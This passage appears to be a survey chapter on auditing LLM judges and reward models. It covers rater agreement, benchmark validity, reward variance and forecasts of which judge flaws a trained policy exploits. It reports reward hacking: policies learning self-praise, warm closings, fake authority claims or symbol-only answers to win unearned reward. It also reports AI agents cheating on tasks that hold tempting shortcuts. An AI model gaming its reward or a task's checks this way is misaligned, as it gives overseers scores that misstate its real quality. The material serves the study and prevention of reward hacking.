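Omar and colleagues simulated raters from a larger and a smaller group with different views. A judge that shared the larger group's view usually passed their standard test, so a pass doesn't show that the judge represents everyone. They propose two stricter versions. One runs the test within each group, which requires at least three ratings from that group for every reply. The other needs no group labels and rejects a judge that makes the panel's ratings noticeably more uniform, because such a judge hides differences among people.

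Passing the test means little when the human raters barely agree. Omar and colleagues found that a judge giving random answers could sometimes pass if the raters' alpha was below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In most of their datasets where people chose between generated images, videos or voices, alpha was below 0.2. A shop that found an alpha of 0.1 for tone should first clarify the question or divide its raters by preference.

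### Random samples and hard cases

A developer looking for a judge's mistakes will want people to read the difficult replies, such as those on which two judges disagree. Reading these replies reveals many errors with little effort, but it doesn't show how often the judge is wrong overall.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to assess cheating rather than tone or relevance. They gave AI agents machine-learning tasks containing a tempting shortcut, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each agent had cheated. The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. The researchers also collected 31 blind human labels, deliberately concentrating on difficult cases. Of the 25 with a clear verdict from everyone, each judge matched the human label on 19, or 76%.

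Prasad and colleagues describe this as a targeted audit, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The judges were probably right more often on ordinary runs. The sample is also small. With 19 out of 25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 89%, even for difficult cases alone. The audit did find shared errors that the 93.6% doesn't reflect. The two judges agreed on 23 of the annotated cases, but the human label contradicted both of them on five. Checking only the cases where the judges disagreed would have missed those five.

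The same study shows why a developer should check agreement separately for each type of case. On tasks where cheating was rare, the two judges agreed on 86.4% of runs, but kappa was only 0.52. On the other two types of task, kappa was 0.89 and 0.94.

A developer can combine the results from both kinds of sample by weighting each result by how common that kind of reply is. Suppose a tenth of the shop's replies are difficult, and the judge is right on 76% of a random sample of these and 98% of a random sample of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 76% + 0.9 × 98%, or about 96%. The developer can report this alongside the 76%, since the overall figure alone would hide the judge's weakness on difficult replies and the 76% alone would make the judge look much worse than it is.

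### Reporting the result

Fiedler advises anyone reporting a judge-based result to state first whether the figure is the judge's raw rate or a corrected one, and to name any correction used. They should give the number of human ratings behind the correction and state whether the rated replies came from the model being evaluated. They should also give the judge's accuracy on good and bad replies separately, with confidence intervals, and explain which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. When comparing two models, they should show whether the judge is equally accurate on both.

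Calderon and colleagues add details about the human raters: who they were, what training and instructions they received, and how well they agreed with one another. These details matter because a developer could make a judge look good by comparing it with careless raters.

If the judge is inaccurate, or much more accurate on one model than on the other, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result. Even good diagnostics don't guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models in his study were almost equally accurate and the judge's reliability looked similar for both, but the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

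## Can failure be predicted before training?

Human ratings of a policy's current replies show how well a score works today. Before paying for a training run, developers also want to know what a policy will learn from that score. Benchmark accuracy predicts this only roughly. A forecast that combines what the judge accepts with what the policy writes has done better, but only in small experiments on mathematics.

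### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Each item in a typical benchmark consists of a message, one good reply and one or more worse ones. The reward model's accuracy is the share of items where it scores the good reply highest. A reward model could get many such items right just by scoring polished writing higher, so the 2024 benchmark RM-Bench separates style from substance. A similar test for the shop might pair a plain reply that says where the refund is with a neatly formatted one that gives the wrong date.

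*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right reply from four, so guessing scores 25%. The six domains are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. The ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

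Of the six domains, focus is the closest to testing relevance, and none tests tone. For focus, a language model altered each message slightly, so that replies to the altered version were off topic for the original. The best reward model overall scored 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 80.5% on focus. A reward model with a high focus score might still accept "Your refund was due on 3 March", because that reply is on topic but unhelpful.

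A single accuracy figure can also hide differences in performance across kinds of preference. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on six kinds separately and finds that they often have difficulty capturing several at once.

### From benchmark score to trained policy

Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts reward models' performance in use. In the best-of-n experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 replies to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the reply it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. Focus scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests directly measured relevance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a relevance benchmark predicts relevance in use.

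Benchmark scores predicted training results less well. The researchers used 17 reward models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 50 to 68 all produced policies that scored around 60. Some of the top-scoring reward models did much worse in training because they came from a different model lineage than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Other benchmarks failed to predict training in the same way. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

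Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge policies trained with different reward models. Nine reward models each scored 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and the team used each set of scores to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes. The best policy was rated 1216 and the original model 1178, which means the policy would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. Of two reward models from the same family, the one with 7 billion parameters produced a better policy than the one with 20 billion (1204 against 1173).

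Pairwise accuracy on earlier human choices predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to reproduce the overall ranking of 20 chatbots barely predicted them, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area. A judge that is excellent on routine questions but poor on angry complaints may therefore be a worse choice for the shop than one that is fairly good at both.

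With only nine policies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the reported 0.77 is the best of many figures that the team compared. DPO also learned from a fixed set of replies here, so the policies had little opportunity to find new ones that the reward model overrated.

Benchmarks may predict training results less well when quality depends on personal taste, as it often does for tone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by how well they capture individual users' preferences. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and the two alternatives it tested did worse.

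### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the gaps between scores matter as well. They define *reward variance* as how widely a reward model's scores spread over the replies that the current policy is likely to write. For a message x and two replies y and y′ sampled from the policy, it equals half the average squared difference between their scores:

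$$\mathrm{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

If the variance in reward is low, small changes to the policy barely change its average reward, so the gradient that guides training is small. As the average variance falls, the time needed to raise quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to that variance raised to the power −1/3.

Suppose two reward models score the refund replies on a scale from −1 to 1, and both rank them perfectly. A typical pair of replies differs by 0.3 under the first model and by 0.01 under the second. The variances are 0.045 and 0.00005, a ratio of 900. The cube root of 900 is about 9.7, so the minimum training time is almost ten times as long with the second model. The comparison makes sense only if both models use the same scale, because multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by 100.

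Razin and colleagues also prove that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training against one that is almost always wrong. The inaccurate model in their theorem ranks at most a fraction 2/m of all pairs of replies correctly, where m is the number of possible replies. For example, a reward model could score one excellent reply far above the rest and put every other pair in the wrong order. Its accuracy would be exactly 2/m, but training against it could still lead the policy to the excellent reply.

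Reward variance also depends on the policy. A judge might easily separate rude replies from polite ones but give almost the same score to every reply from a policy that is always polite, so it would be useful early in training and nearly useless later. A benchmark with a fixed set of replies can't measure this change.

The proofs assume exact gradients, and some also assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible reply. They don't include GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps between rewards and any noise in them. Razin and colleagues report that their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters still agreed with the theory.

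*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) raises another objection, that accuracy treats every error as harmful even though different errors affect training differently. For instance, a judge's error on a reply that the policy never writes has no effect. A forecast of failure therefore has to account for which errors the policy will encounter.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang and colleagues avoided this by adding one known bias at a time, in an environment they call CHERRL. One judge scores each reply against a rubric. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, and replies with that feature score an extra 0.5. The four features were particular words, a fixed structure, self-praise and a warm tone (polite or reassuring closing phrases). For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter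 policy once on general instructions and once on health questions, for eight runs in total.

They dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of high-scoring replies with the feature. The table gives the most common onset across the 12 pairs of thresholds they tried, with the full range in brackets.

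| Bias | Task | Onset, in training steps | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Health | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Words | Health | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Words | Instructions | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Structure | Instructions | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| Tone | Instructions | not exploited | |
| Structure | Health | not exploited | |

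The *odds ratio* compares how common the feature was in good and bad replies during the first 60 steps, with replies classified as good or bad using the unbiased score. A value of 1 means no association. If 30% of bad replies contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.57 would mean that about 20% of good ones did.

Models tended to pick up a bias sooner when it was more common in good replies. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a bias along with whatever made the replies good. Self-praise was more common in bad replies, so ordinary training worked against it at first. The rank correlation between the odds ratio for a bias appearing in good replies and its onset is −0.83, but there were only six runs, and ratios near 1 are unstable. For the structure bias, the ratio was 0.86 over 60 steps and 1.01 over 30.

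The odds ratio also gives little advance warning. It requires 60 steps of training, and the policy began exploiting the tone bias only eight steps later.

On health questions, the policy exploited the tone bias before any other, but it never exploited that bias on general instructions. The researchers suspect that friendly closings are so rare in replies to general instructions that the policy had little chance to encounter the bonus. Training on health questions raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the tone bonus, but only to 43.2 with it.

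In one test that needs no training, the researchers asked the untrained policy to write replies with each feature. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for the particular words, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for structure. The structure bias was also the slowest to spread once the policy had found it. An easy feature such as a warm closing can therefore spread quickly, but the test doesn't measure how often the policy would write one without being asked.

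### How often the policy meets the flaw

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the policy's habits with the judge's errors. A flawed pattern can earn reward only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Its *exposure* is the expected number of times this happens in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

N is the number of replies per step, p is the share of the starting policy's replies that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern.

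The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using a judge that compared each answer with the known one. They studied 14 classes of worthless answer, including bare symbols, random text, fake system messages and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. The untrained policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760, so the team fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. They made three starting policies this way. Each class made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the combination differed for each policy.

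One later run used only two classes. The policy claimed special authority for its answer in 2.13% of replies, and the judge accepted such claims 61% of the time. It offered an empty explanation in 0.59% of replies, and the judge accepted these 90% of the time. With 256 replies per step, the exposures were

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.33 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.36$$

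The false-positive rate alone would have predicted that the policy would exploit empty explanations first. Exposure correctly predicted claims of authority, which the policy began to exploit at step 60. The researchers had predicted step 82, with a likely range of 44 to 153.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and in 12 runs the policy exploited a flaw. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors by AUROC, calculated on 24 of the runs. AUROC is the probability that a predictor scores an exploited pattern higher than an unexploited one, and 0.5 is chance.

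| Predictor | First exploited pattern named, out of 12 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's use of the pattern alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | cannot name one | 0.379 |

This comparison puts accuracy at a disadvantage as a predictor because each judge has the same accuracy value for every pattern. Even so, a value below 0.5 means that more accurate judges tended to be exploited more. One judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers and another on 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted answers made only of symbols on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

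The false-positive rate alone has an AUROC almost as high as exposure's, so it is a reasonable guide to which flaws are dangerous. Exposure mainly adds a prediction of which flaw will be exploited first and roughly when. It correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs that used only two classes, and doubling it about halved the time to onset.

Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of those six runs, the other pattern had taken over by the end, and each time the judge accepted that pattern more often than the first. Blocking a flaw may also delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the researchers used an exact rule to reject the pattern that the policy had previously exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

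All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early answers to hard problems, compared with nearly two thirds for easy ones, so an accepted trick received about 2.6 times the advantage. To spread, a pattern also needs to do better than the policy's other replies. One class had the highest exposure in its run, but the judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers in general, so its advantage was too small for it to spread.

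These results come from one small policy, 300 training steps and patterns that the researchers planted. The first pattern exploited in a run always had an exposure of at least 1.92, while the natural exposures were below 0.03. The experiments show which planted flaw a policy exploits first, but they provide much less evidence about which flaws would emerge without planting.

### An audit for a tone or relevance score

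The shop could combine these methods into an audit of its judge before training:

1. Have people compare replies written by the starting policy, and measure the judge's pairwise accuracy separately for each type of message. Give most attention to the worst type.
2. Have the judge score eight replies to each message, then score the same replies again. If the differences between replies are no larger than the differences between the two rounds, the judge has little to teach this policy.
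3. List the ways in which a bad reply might please the judge, such as sympathy without an answer, repetition of the question or praise of its own helpfulness. Reading replies that the judge accepted and people rejected will suggest more.
4. Sample a few thousand replies and count how often each pattern occurs. Count separately for difficult messages, where the judge accepts few replies.
5. Measure how often the judge accepts bad replies that follow each pattern.
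6. Multiply the two rates, correct the flaw with the highest exposure, and repeat steps 4 to 6.
7. Write down the forecast, then test it in a short training run.

The figures below are invented, and assume 256 replies per step.

| Pattern | Share of replies | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy without an answer | 6% | 40% | 6.1 |
| Repeating the question | 2% | 70% | 3.6 |
| Self-praise | 0.1% | 95% | 0.2 |

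The audit ranks sympathy without an answer as the most urgent problem, as long as the judge accepts less than 40% of the policy's replies overall. If the judge accepts more, this pattern has no advantage over the others. A test of the judge alone would rank self-praise first. If self-praise appeared in none of 4,000 replies, its true share would probably be below 0.075% and its exposure below 0.2, so it could wait. It should not be ignored, because a pattern with a high acceptance rate can become dominant later.

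None of these studies tested the whole audit on tone or relevance. Step 1 has some support from policies trained on general chat, and step 2 from Razin and colleagues' theory and experiments. Steps 4 to 6 have worked only on mathematics. Of these experiments, only CHERRL rewarded tone, and its bias was artificial.

The method suits relevance better than tone. People can usually agree that a reply repeats the question without answering it, so the shop can count such replies and measure how often the judge accepts them. An apology is harder to classify because it may improve one reply and spoil another. Many judges also give graded marks instead of accepting or rejecting replies. For these, the shop could replace the false-positive rate with a measure of how far the judge's marks for a pattern exceed human ratings. This seems a natural extension, but nobody in these studies tried it, and the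 1.92 threshold for a first exploit in the mathematics runs wouldn't apply.

Step 3 is the weakest part of the audit because it covers only patterns that someone has thought of, so the shop would still need to monitor the run for others. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that reads training logs and compares early replies with later ones. Across six runs, its best version was off by an average of 20 steps in dating the start of an exploit. It put the start of the tone exploit at step 75 instead of 68. Simpler monitors that judged samples from fixed steps in isolation missed three of the six cases, including tone. A friendly closing looks harmless in any single reply, and the problem is visible only when most replies start to have one.
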